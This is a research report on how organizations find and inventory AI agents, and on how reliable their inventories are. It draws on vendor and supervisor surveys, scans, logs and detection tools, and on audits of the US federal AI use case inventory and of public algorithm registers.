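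The Alliance also distinguishes between having enough visibility for daily operations and having enough to be sure every agent is under control. A respondent who meant the first kind could honestly claim high visibility while not knowing about many agents.

The survey gives a company some idea of where to search. Respondents most often found unexpected agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by online software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows made by developers (40%). But respondents could only find agents where they looked, so a low figure for a place might only mean that few companies searched it.

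### Samples, sponsors and definitions

The 418 respondents chose to fill in an online questionnaire, so the 82% may be off by more than about four percentage points either way, the margin of error for a random sample of that many organizations. People who have just found a rogue agent may be more willing to answer questions about them. People who follow the Alliance's work may also search more thoroughly than most, which would raise the number of discoveries while making their inventories better than average. Each respondent also answers for a whole organization, including departments they may know little about.

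A more obvious concern is that the survey's sponsor, Token Security, sells software that discovers agents. The sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, because asking companies whether they found even one unknown agent in a year is likely to produce a high share of yes answers, particularly among large companies, and a high share helps sell the software. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, which gives some protection against misreporting but doesn't remove the bias in the question.

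The surveys' results also differ by more than random variation would explain. In autumn 2025, 40% of organizations in the Strata survey had agents in production. In January 2026, 85% in the Aembit survey did. Adoption was growing quickly, but it's unlikely to have doubled in about three months. Reports of security incidents involving agents rose from 47% in the Zenity survey to 65% in the Token Security survey over a similar period. In the Anjuna survey of financial firms, 20% knew of an AI-related incident and another 21% weren't sure (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that 62% of those firms had deployed agents. Differences in industry, sample and wording probably account for much of the variation between surveys.

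The definition of an agent matters at least as much. Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, covered 740 executives at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more. Of these, 51% said they had agents in production, but only 24% had deployed anything that Sinequa considered a true agent. So more than half of the companies that reported live agents had none by Sinequa's definition. Similarly, Gartner (2025) found that 75% of its respondents were piloting or deploying "some form of AI agents", or had already done so, but only 15% were considering fully autonomous ones.

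A looser definition of "agent" can change an inventory result in either direction. It gives a company more things to list and possibly miss, but many of the additions may be assistants on an official platform, which are easy to count. Surveys also differ in what the inventory covers. Larridin, which sells software for measuring AI use, surveyed more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees and found that 38% believed they had a complete inventory of AI applications. One application may host hundreds of agents, so a complete list of applications is not necessarily a complete list of agents. The leaders could also believe their inventory was complete because they didn't know about the applications missing from it.

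### What governance staff want an inventory to record

Interviews can explain why people want an inventory, even though they can't measure how good inventories are. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts at large companies that were expanding their use of agents. They combined this with a survey of 370 executives who help make AI governance decisions.

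Nearly all the interviewees agreed that a company can't explain what its agents do until it has an inventory of them. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. They wanted the inventory to show which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

For each agent they also wanted a card with more detail: its developer, risk assessment, inputs and outputs, abilities, expected behavior, level of autonomy, and the tools and other agents it interacts with. The card should include evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. A healthcare practitioner explained that an employee who is cleared to see patients' records might build an agent and share it with a colleague who isn't, and the colleague could then get the records by asking the agent. An entry that names the agent's owner but not whose permissions it runs under would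 hide this problem.

Besides a list, the interviewees wanted maps of which agents depend on which others, so that they could see what a failure would affect, and a record of the permissions active when an agent made a decision. Elsayed and Jones suggest that software should fill in the cards from the platforms where agents run, because a document written only once quickly goes out of date.

Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's governance experts for their insights. The executive survey also supports the inventory finding less than its size suggests, because its reported results concern other safeguards. In it, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The case for starting with an inventory rests on the ten interviews. It is a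 sensible case, but the interviewees' companies were already struggling with thousands of agents, so they were likely to make it.

### Evidence from financial supervisors

Financial supervisors, which do not sell discovery software, also run surveys. The largest recent one is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on October 26. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents.

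Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, most of them to support decisions. Only 46% had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments, so the manufacturer's invoice agent would be unusual at a British bank. The 80% probably also includes some firms whose systems only give advice, which wouldn't count as agents under a definition that requires them to act.

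The survey's results are partly consistent with the vendors'. 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reviewed their systems periodically. Similarly, companies in the Token Security survey did better at documenting agents than at retiring them. But neither DIGIT nor Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, mentions a question about agent inventories, so the survey can't confirm or contradict the 82%.

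The number of AI systems that firms reported varied widely. Almost half reported ten or fewer, as Wraight notes, while ten firms accounted for 43% of the total. Some of the low counts may be correct, but others could come from firms that count an office assistant as one system even though their staff have built fifty agents inside it. While 77% of respondents said they knew their own AI systems in depth, only 24% said so of systems from outside suppliers.

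In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's financial firms, examined a selection of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. In an April 2026 letter to the industry, APRA (2026) said that systems for managing identity and access hadn't yet adjusted to AI agents, and that controls over decommissioning AI were weak. It also said that staff were using AI tools outside approved controls, and that firms often relied on written policy or on detecting such use afterwards instead of blocking it. APRA now expects every firm it supervises to keep an inventory of its AI tools and uses.

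The FCA reached similar conclusions about British firms in a separate paper in October 2026. It found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to Wraight (2026) in *Data Quality for AI Governance*.

APRA's findings make the vendors' reports of shared accounts, unclear ownership and poor retirement of agents more believable, because APRA had no sponsor and found related weaknesses. They don't support any particular percentage, since APRA gave none and chose which firms to examine. Firms also have a reason to look good to a regulator that can penalize them, so supervisors' surveys may understate problems that vendors' surveys tend to exaggerate.

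No supervisor or statistical office appears to have published a survey of how complete companies' agent inventories are. A supervisor could ask each firm when it last searched for agents, how many it found, and how many of those were already on its list. The answers would give a rough estimate of each firm's coverage and identify firms that had never searched.

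## What scans, logs and other traces reveal about agents in use

### Six places to search

A company that searches for its agents has six main places to look, and none of them holds traces of every agent.

| Where to look | Trace | Agents a search tends to find | Agents it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and authorization logs | Applications that staff have allowed into company accounts | Agents with their own account or grant of access | Agents that use a person's password or a copied key |
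| Network traffic | Connections to known model providers | Agents on the company network that call a listed provider | Local models, laptops elsewhere, providers not on the list |
| Staff machines | Installed programs, running processes, settings files | Coding assistants, desktop agents, some homemade scripts | Cloud agents, agents inside virtual machines, scripts that run briefly |
| Code repositories | Agent frameworks, prompts, tool definitions | Agents written as code, even when they aren't running | Low-code agents, scripts that nobody uploaded |
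| Agent platforms' administrative interfaces | The platform's own list of agents | Agents that staff built on that platform | Agents built anywhere else |
| Invoices and usage records | Charges, keys, models and volumes | Agents that use a paid model on a company account | Local models, personal accounts, agents inside a flat-rate subscription |

Authorization logs are useful for finding agents that employees connect to office software. When an employee clicks "allow" to let an agent read a work calendar, the login system can record which application got access and what it may do. Okta, which sells identity software, collects records of these permissions through a browser plugin, but only in browsers that the employer manages. The records also identify only the application, so they don't show how many agents, if any, it runs.

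Agent platforms are the easiest place to search, since a platform needs each agent's configuration to run it. Okta's product imports lists of agents from Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock. If the finance team had built the original invoice agent on one of these platforms, and somebody had connected that platform to Okta, the import would have found the agent.

Network monitoring relies on a catalog of known services. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that Microsoft's product can't discover applications outside its catalog of more than 31,000. Monitoring also doesn't identify which program opened a connection, so it can't distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script that calls the same provider.

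Code repositories contain evidence of agents that helped write the code and of agents that the code will start, and the two are easy to mix up. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, which estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% used coding agents to help write their code. To find the agents its code will start, a company has to look for frameworks and tool definitions, as AgentFlow does, and then check whether anybody runs the code.

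Staff machines, at least those of programmers, hold many traces of agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. Microsoft's Defender now searches laptops for a list of named agents. It counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so it records two agents if one person has the same assistant on two laptops.

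### A test on one laptop

A list of named products won't include a script that an employee wrote last week. An alternative is to look for behavior typical of an agent, such as keeping a connection open to an outside service and running commands. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested this idea and a new open-source tool, Agent Detector, on a Windows laptop.

The researchers wrote 12 artificial agents, most of which contacted real model services with an invalid key and ran harmless commands. They also ran nine ordinary workloads, such as downloading and installing software packages. Three of these were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as some of the agents but contacted a service with no AI, such as Python's package index. The researchers ran each agent and workload five times and counted those that each detector flagged in most of the runs.

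| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Ordinary workloads wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 |
| A script with a secure web connection that starts a command shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a secure web connection that starts a command shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral rules inevitably flagged all three twins, because an agent and its twin differ only in the service they contact. Agent Detector identifies that service from the addresses the laptop has recently looked up, or from address ranges a provider has published, and then checks whether the connected program also runs commands.

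The perfect score overstates Agent Detector's reliability, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers changed two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test, two of the agents appeared in only three of the five runs, and every scan took place within seconds of the agent starting. Windows soon deletes its records of the addresses it has looked up. When the researchers left agents connected for six minutes to four providers that share their addresses with other services, Agent Detector recognized the connection in 168 of 288 scans, and in none after 295 seconds. It normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that had opened such a connection long before the scan. Anthropic publishes its own address range, which avoids the problem for agents that use its models directly.

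Agents that work in bursts are harder to detect. Agent Detector detected one such agent in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. At that rate, eight hourly scans would have about a 98% chance of detecting it at least once, if it worked all day and the scans were independent. But hourly scans at ten past the hour would never detect a script that runs for only five seconds at the start of each hour. The tool also missed an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an intermediary with an unfamiliar address.

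Continuous logging of processes and connections would catch the five-second script, but it would produce much more data to store and search. *Detecting Shadow AI* didn't test continuous logging.

### Telling agents from scripts and people

Website operators face a similar problem because they see only the requests and clicks that reach their sites. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examines whether a single request is enough for a server to recognize a bot that uses a language model. It compares 12 tools, from traditional web scrapers to AI agents, on features such as network addresses, encryption settings and browser details. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) argues that identifying agents differs from ordinary bot detection because a traditional bot often follows a fixed routine, while an agent's actions change with its prompt.

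An agent's actions may reveal which model it uses. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trained a classifier to identify the model behind a browser agent from what the agent did on a page. However, all the agents in a given experiment used the same browser software, and the patterns that identify an agent depend on both the model and the software. A classifier trained on one combination might not recognize the same model in another product.

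Network traffic carries similar clues, even when encrypted. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites one system that identified which agent produced a given stream of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. That is impressive for a laboratory test, but a company usually has far more scripts than agents. If it runs 100 agents and 10,000 scripts, a detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the scripts will produce 190 alerts, of which 100 are false.

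Software is sometimes easier to distinguish from people, such as when a clerk's account makes 300 payments in a minute, which is faster than anyone could type them. But an ordinary payment script could do that too, so the log is a better reason to talk to the clerk than to add an entry to the agent inventory.

### Counts from customers and from the internet

Companies that sell discovery software can combine its findings across their customers. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 80% of AI tools had no IT oversight, according to the security vendor Reco's data from large enterprises on its platform. This is better evidence than a survey answer because software recorded the activity. But the figure counts tools rather than agents. If the 20% of tools that IT oversees include the platform where staff build most of their agents, a company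 could oversee most of its agents even though 80% of its tools have no oversight.

Reco also estimated that small and medium-sized businesses have 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees, or about 41 in a firm of 100 people. Muncaster doesn't say how many firms either result is based on, and Reco's customers aren't a random sample of companies.

Internet-wide scans, which don't depend on customers, contact public addresses and record which ones respond as a particular kind of software would. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a scan that began on April 24, 2026, and had found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses by April 28. By May 6, Censys had more than 21,000 servers in its data. Much of that increase may be because the new scanner was still finding servers that already existed.

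Censys queried each server for a list of what it offered but did not use any of its tools. It classed 687 services as offering control of a computer, including about 90 with tools named "run_command" or something similar. One appeared to be somebody's personal laptop, open to commands from the internet. Another offered what looked like a company's production passwords, but Censys concluded it was probably a decoy or a test.

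*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including software registries, certificate records and Censys. The last of four scans in July covered 4,110 candidate addresses, of which 296 responded as MCP servers. Across all four scans, Padilla confirmed 640 servers. Of the 464 confirmed on July 21, 193 didn't respond three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers putting servers up and taking them down quickly, though a temporary fault would look the same.

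The security figures are also easy to misread. Of the 414 servers that Padilla tested in depth, 380 lacked OAuth, but some of those required a key or a fixed token instead. In the July 21 scan, 106 of 464 servers let anyone use their tools without a credential.

Capture-recapture gives far too low a total when applied to Padilla's last two scans, which drew on the same sources. The scans had 271 servers in common, and the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives a total of about 507, although Censys had already found more than 21,000.

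Directories have the opposite fault of listing servers that no longer work. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a collection of 64,611 servers. Researchers got about 37,300 of them, or 58%, running well enough to analyze. Existing security scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but the researchers judged those ratings unreliable. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers, and that some of them pointed to expired domains.

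An MCP server isn't an agent, and one server can supply tools to a hundred agents or to none. Many servers run only on the user's own machine, where an outside scan can't reach them. In Reco's sample of 500 public MCP servers, just over a quarter had a network address, so even a perfect internet scan would have missed the rest.

Broader counts of AI software have the same difficulty. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 public systems running 44 AI-related products in July, up from about 164,000 the previous October. Nearly 114,000 of them ran n8n, a workflow automation tool that can connect agents to other services but can also run workflows without an agent.

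Published counts of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves, vary widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives 21,639 exposed installations on January 31, 2026. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SecurityScorecard had counted 28,663 addresses. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives 63,070 installations that responded to Censys's probes on March 31, while *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of more than 500,000 in late March. Sabin reports that Censys counted more than 54,000 control panels in July.

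The eightfold difference probably comes from the counting methods, since growth can't explain it within the same few days. Censys's January search, for example, matched only two page titles, both using earlier names for the software, so it would have missed an installation with any other title. Counts based on a described probe or search deserve more trust than the half-million figure.

Scans often don't show who owns an installation, either. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* describes this problem for industrial control systems, about 70% of which are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registered owner of the address is often the telephone company. Similarly, 22% of the MCP services that Censys found in April were on Amazon's networks. A company can still search these scans for its own addresses and domain names, which might reveal a server that a former employee left running.

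### AI writing in official documents

Outsiders can check a government's public documents for AI use, even though they can't scan its internal systems. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for signs of AI writing in 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese official sources. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates what share of a text a language model wrote, and compared the results for 2024–2026 with those for 2021, before such models were widely available.

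The detector's scores for 2021 were close to zero for all ten sources. By 2026, four sources had statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The detector flagged an average of 13% of each document from China's internet regulator (95% confidence interval 7% to 19%) and 10% in *Military Review*, a US Army journal (4% to 17%). The average across sources was 7% for China and 5% for the United States. Some samples were tiny, including the five documents for 2026 from the White House science office, which had no signal.

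The method could help check a government's own list of its AI uses. If an agency declares no writing tools but its press releases start to score 20%, an auditor has a reason to ask which tools its staff use. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running the detector every month on a fixed set of sources and following up a change with interviews or a search of purchasing records. The idea is attractive because a journalist or a foreign researcher could run the detector without the government's cooperation.

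The two highest scores in the American sample, though, came from *Military Review* and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Department of Defense is exempt from the US requirement to publish an inventory, so there was little to compare the American results with. The detector could show AI use in an area with no public list, but not that a published list was wrong.

A high score is also weak evidence about agents. An official who asks a chatbot to smooth a paragraph may produce the same score as an agent that researches, writes and publishes a notice by itself. Outside researchers write some of *Military Review*'s essays, perhaps on their own computers, so a high score there may not reflect the publisher's own use of AI. An agent that pays invoices or sorts benefit claims may publish nothing, so a score of zero isn't evidence that no such agent exists.

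Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that paraphrasing can defeat detectors such as Pangram, and that these tools can misclassify unfamiliar kinds of writing. Few independent tests cover Pangram's performance in Chinese, which makes the comparison between the two countries especially uncertain. Pangram also helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend reporting overall trends instead of accusing the writer of any one document.

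### Model providers' records as a second list

Staff can leave an agent off a form, but an agent that uses a commercial model normally needs somebody's account with a provider, and the provider has to keep records to send a bill. These records typically include the account, API key, model, time and amount of text processed. The provider may also store the prompts and replies for a while.

If the manufacturer's inventory lists ten keys from one provider and the provider's records show 14 in use, the security team has four keys to trace. A key used most at the end of each month might belong to an invoice agent, but it might also belong to several agents or to a chatbot that only answers questions. If the provider keeps the text, it can see a payment request in the model's output, but only the bank knows whether the payment went through.

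Scans, logs and other traces are more independent of the inventory than another staff survey would be, because they don't rely on staff to report agents. They aren't fully independent, since both they and the inventory are likely to miss an agent that an employee pays for personally.

The records are also scattered. *Detecting Shadow AI* explains that a company can buy an agent's access to a model from the developer, through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, or through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which resells many models through one connection. When the company uses an aggregator, the developer may see only the aggregator as its customer, and the aggregator holds the records that would identify the company. The company can often switch an agent from one route to another by changing a single setting.

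Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can remove this second list. If an employee runs one on a laptop with a program such as Ollama, the agent's calls to the model never leave the machine, so no outside company processes them or bills for them. The employer has to search the laptop instead. Agent Detector found a simulated local model in its test, but it relies on the usual connection settings or on recognizable software components, which a user can change. Where the model runs matters more than whether its weights are public, since an agent that uses an open-weight model on a hosting service leaves billing records there.

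A company can already ask for usage data on its own accounts, but wider sharing would be harder to justify. A competitor could infer from usage volumes which department is automating its work, and stored prompts could contain suppliers' bank details or the terms of an unannounced merger. A search for employees' personal accounts would expose what they do in their own time. For most reconciliation, the security team needs only a list of the company's API keys, the models they call and the date each was last used.

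### What a search reveals about staff

Searching staff laptops raises privacy problems too. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or files, and it saves the names of settings that hold passwords or keys, but not their values. But *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that hourly results still add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

Some methods reveal much more. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' replies from encrypted traffic and worked out the topic of 53%. A company that analyzed its network this way to find agents could learn that an employee had asked about an illness or a new job.

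European law limits such searches. Under the EU's data protection rules, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting data, must collect no more than the purpose requires, and must tell employees about it. If the risk to employees is likely to be high, the employer must also assess the effects in advance. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing a means of monitoring staff. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that employees' consent is a poor legal basis, because they can rarely refuse their employer freely.

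Vendors and researchers differ on whether to tell people when a search finds an agent. According to Microsoft's guidance for its discovery feature, users "are not notified or affected". Agent Detector instead shows a notice that users must acknowledge, which lists the agents it found and links to the company's policy. This seems the better default for an inventory, since the person who reads the notice can often explain what the agent is for. However, the notice returns every hour while the agent is there, and people may stop reading it or move the agent to a personal laptop.

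A company can reduce the intrusion by deleting the older hourly results and keeping only the date when a scan last saw each agent.

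## What audits found in inventories that authorities already require

Outsiders can rarely check a company's agent inventory. Lists of AI systems that governments must publish are easier to study, because auditors can question the officials who wrote the entries and check those entries against the rules. Several audits and academic studies have examined one such list, the US federal AI use case inventory. It covers all kinds of AI, from chatbots to models that select tax returns for audit, but agencies fill it in much as a company's departments would fill in a list of agents.

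### How the federal inventory works

A 2020 executive order first directed US agencies to publish inventories, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made this a legal duty until 2027. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the questions and combines the agencies' answers in one public file. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) counted 710 entries in the 2023 file, 2,133 in the 2024 file and 3,611 in the 2025 file.

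Each entry covers a use case, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, describes in *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026) as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI. Agencies must include pilots, unfinished projects and uses that ended within the past year, so many of the 3,611 entries may not be working systems. The same product can also appear more than once. For example, the Department of Justice has listed a Thomson Reuters product twice because two of its bureaus use it.

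Public inventories leave out some AI uses. The Department of Defense doesn't have to publish an inventory, and other agencies can omit classified uses, uses they consider sensitive, certain research, and some common commercial products. These exceptions can cover a large share of an agency's uses. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 107 uses on its internal list in December 2024 and published 49 of them.

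The questions have changed with every release. The 2023 file had 10 fields, the 2024 file 62 and the 2025 file 36. The rules on what to list also changed. Agencies had to include every regression model (a basic statistical tool), however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

In 2024, agencies had to state whether a use that affected people's rights or safety could act without direct human involvement. In 2025, OMB dropped that question and introduced a fixed list of techniques that includes "agentic AI". Readers can now search for entries that agencies have labeled this way, but can't see whether any of those systems acts without a person's approval.

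How much an agency must report about an AI use depends mainly on how it classifies that use. In 2024, agencies had to answer the most questions about uses classed as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In 2025, OMB merged these classes into "high-impact", which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies have to answer the questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for high-impact uses that are deployed. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* explains that agencies had until early April 2026 to document minimum safeguards for these uses, and must stop any that don't comply.

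### What auditors found at the agencies

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined fiscal year 2022 inventories from 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, and three reported none. Measured against the information that federal guidance required, five agencies' inventories were comprehensive for every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. For example, some didn't give a use's stage of development, and two included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

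GAO's audit mainly tested whether agencies had filled in the form properly, so an agency could have passed with half of its AI missing from the inventory. GAO told 15 agencies to correct their inventories, and most of the agencies that received recommendations from the audit agreed at least in part. The Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it.

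Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), whose study Das and colleagues cite, found that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published their required inventories.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of the latest to publish, releasing its first inventory on March 12, 2026. GAO reviewed its policies and an internal list and questioned officials, who said they had believed from 2021 to 2023 that the agency had no AI to report. But it had adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. The officials had missed it because they hadn't asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office.

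In 2024, the SBA introduced an agency-wide form and compiled an internal list of 21 uses. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December but didn't. Officials couldn't tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the key decisions. The agency paused all of its AI in March 2025. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reported that the agency then missed the January 2026 deadline for the next inventory. It published seven entries that March. All seven had operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that the projects were at an early stage and had no end users.

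GAO's audit of the IRS was more thorough because it looked for missing AI uses as well as faulty entries. The IRS's internal list for June 2025 had 126 active uses, 65 of which the agency didn't have to publish. Auditors checked whether the required fields were complete and the dates consistent. They also read other documents and interviewed officials about AI that seemed to be missing.

GAO found problems in 62 entries in the IRS's AI inventory. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, nearly 10% had no status or stage of development, and at least 10% left out a business unit that had worked on them. The inventory also omitted some AI. A contractor, ID.me, was using AI to verify taxpayers' identities, which IRS officials said they hadn't known. Criminal investigators had several AI tools for gathering online information to build cases. GAO gave these as examples and didn't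 estimate how many uses were missing.

However, dates on the list give a rough idea of past coverage. The IRS had started 43 uses before August 2022 that it didn't add to its internal list until 2023 or later. Its first public list, in August 2022, had ten entries. That was less than a quarter of the uses already under way, though some of the others may have been exempt. The IRS also took 31 months to list a system for identifying insider threats, which it began work on in November 2022 and listed in June 2025.

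Late entries also make the growth of the federal inventory hard to interpret. The number of entries grew 70% from 2024 to 2025, which FedScoop described as a jump in AI use across the government, but some of the new entries may describe AI that agencies had used for years.

The IRS and GAO also disagreed about what counts as one use. One entry covered a model that the IRS built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later began using it to select returns for ordinary audits. GAO counted three uses because each could have its own risks, while IRS officials counted one because the goal was similar. Another entry combined a tool that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code. GAO has the better argument on this entry, since the project team confirmed that the two tools work independently.

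IRS officials gave several reasons for the poor entries. The team that manages the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors in early 2025 and stopped reviewing entries for quality. It also accepted incomplete entries because it preferred a name and a contact person to no entry. The criminal investigators said the 2024 rules were unclear about commercial tools, and that listing their own might have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven more uses.

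The IRS hadn't searched its contracts for AI either, although about 80% of the uses it listed involved a contractor. Procurement officials pointed out that a contract usually describes the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. But an official who had tested keyword searches thought they would work, and the IRS already owned software that could search the full text of its contracts. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations.

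A better list might have saved the IRS money as well. Officials in one unit told GAO that they might not have built a tool for analyzing one tax form if they had known sooner that another unit had a similar one.

### Following the same use from year to year

Das and colleagues (2026) tried to follow individual uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 files to see what happens to entries from one year to the next, which an audit of a single year's list can't show. This was difficult because the files have no identifiers that stay the same from year to year. The 2024 file has no identifiers, the other two use different formats, and 704 entries in the 2025 file have no identifier.

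The researchers first linked entries with the same identifier or nearly the same title. For the rest, a program scored every possible pair on how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were, and proposed the best matches. One researcher reviewed the promising pairs. For example, he rejected a match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" and marked a pair of virtual assistants as uncertain.

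This matched 1,332 of the 2024 entries, or 62%, to entries from 2025. Only 150 uses could be followed through all three years. The public files don't show whether the 801 unmatched entries from 2024 describe projects that ended or projects that an agency renamed, merged or split.

In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the matched uses as affecting rights or safety. A year later, they classified 228 of these as high-impact and 44 as not, so they didn't have to answer the questions about safeguards for the 44. They labeled 16 of the 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. They labeled the other 28 "not high-impact", which doesn't require one, and gave no explanation for 18 of them.

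The written reasons were often uninformative. Across the 2025 file, 109 entries in the "presumed" class gave a reason, but only 69 of the texts were different. All 32 of the Justice Department's entries used the same sentence, which repeated the official definition. Agencies also applied the classes inconsistently. PATTERN, a tool that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, has two entries in the 2025 file. The Justice Department's research and grants office classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons didn't.

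Agencies may have moved the 44 uses for reasons other than avoiding work, since OMB had changed the classes and some of the earlier labels may have been too cautious. Agencies may also have moved some uses the other way. Of 1,045 matched uses that affected neither rights nor safety in 2024, 902 became "not high-impact", and the remaining 143 received some other label or none. An outsider has no way to tell whether an agency changed a label to correct it or for its own convenience.

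Das and colleagues also compared answers to questions that agencies had to answer about the same use in both 2024 and 2025. On four of these questions, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. In 2024, the Justice Department left the question about personal data blank in every entry where it was required, and in 2025 it left none blank. The VA answered that question almost every time in 2024, then left it blank in all 159 entries in 2025. These changes came mostly from how two departments filled in the form, so a government-wide average would wrongly suggest a gradual change in openness.

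In 2024, the VA's entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score listed the patient data that the score used, including race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025, those answers were blank, though nothing indicates that the system had changed. According to news reports that Das and colleagues cite, after the April 2026 deadline the VA completed its answers about safeguards for most high-impact uses and moved the others to classes that didn't require them.

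Some answers changed in substance between years. In its 2024 entry for the Hurricane Score, which staff use in managing individual cases, the Department of Homeland Security described a process for contesting an outcome. In the 2025 entry, it said that the law ruled out an appeal, and it no longer listed country of origin among the personal characteristics the score used. The department explained neither change, and anyone with only the 2025 file wouldn't know about the earlier answers.

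The main file no longer includes most ordinary commercial AI. In 2024, each entry stated whether the use was one of 19 common tasks for commercial products, such as summarizing a long report. In 2025, OMB asked each agency, in a separate file, whether it used commercial AI for each of 20 tasks. The share of agencies that reported using it to summarize long reports rose from 39.0% to 86.7%, partly because an agency now had to answer only once. Of the 45 agencies in the separate file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot. The file doesn't show which offices use commercial AI, with what data or under whose supervision. A "yes" for the whole agency also wouldn't reveal an agent that an employee built inside such a product.

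Comparing the inventory with other official records could help to fill these gaps. In *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*, Lurie, Fauser and colleagues (2026) tried this with notices about systems that hold records on individuals and requests for approval to collect information from the public, both of which agencies must produce for other reasons. According to Das and colleagues, Lurie's team found it hard to follow a system from one source to another because there were again no lasting identifiers, the sources described systems at different levels of detail, and the inventory came out only once a year. A second list is therefore not enough for reconciliation unless both lists identify each system by the same name or number.

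### Software licenses and public algorithm registers

Agencies have had similar problems with inventories of software licenses. GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2014) found that only two of 24 major agencies had a comprehensive inventory of the licenses they paid for. That audit is old and used a different standard, so the result isn't directly comparable with the five of 20 for AI. But software licenses are easier to list than AI uses, because each one normally comes with a contract and a bill.

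Governments elsewhere have mostly made their AI lists voluntary. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 35 of 36 governments used AI in at least one area. Three had mandatory lists of AI uses, and ten had voluntary ones. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from 17 national and international registers and concluded that registers don't directly reflect how much AI governments use, because their contents also depend on who must report, which questions are on the form and how officials collect the answers.

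The Netherlands has had public registers since 2020, when Amsterdam launched one of the first. Studies reviewed by Das and colleagues found that Dutch organizations disclosed algorithms selectively and that their register management was immature and varied widely. A separate study of algorithm registers identified problems, including wrongful denials of benefits, that readers couldn't have discovered from the register entries. In Germany, two register platforms published no requirement to update entries and kept no earlier versions, so someone investigating a past decision might find only a later description of the algorithm.

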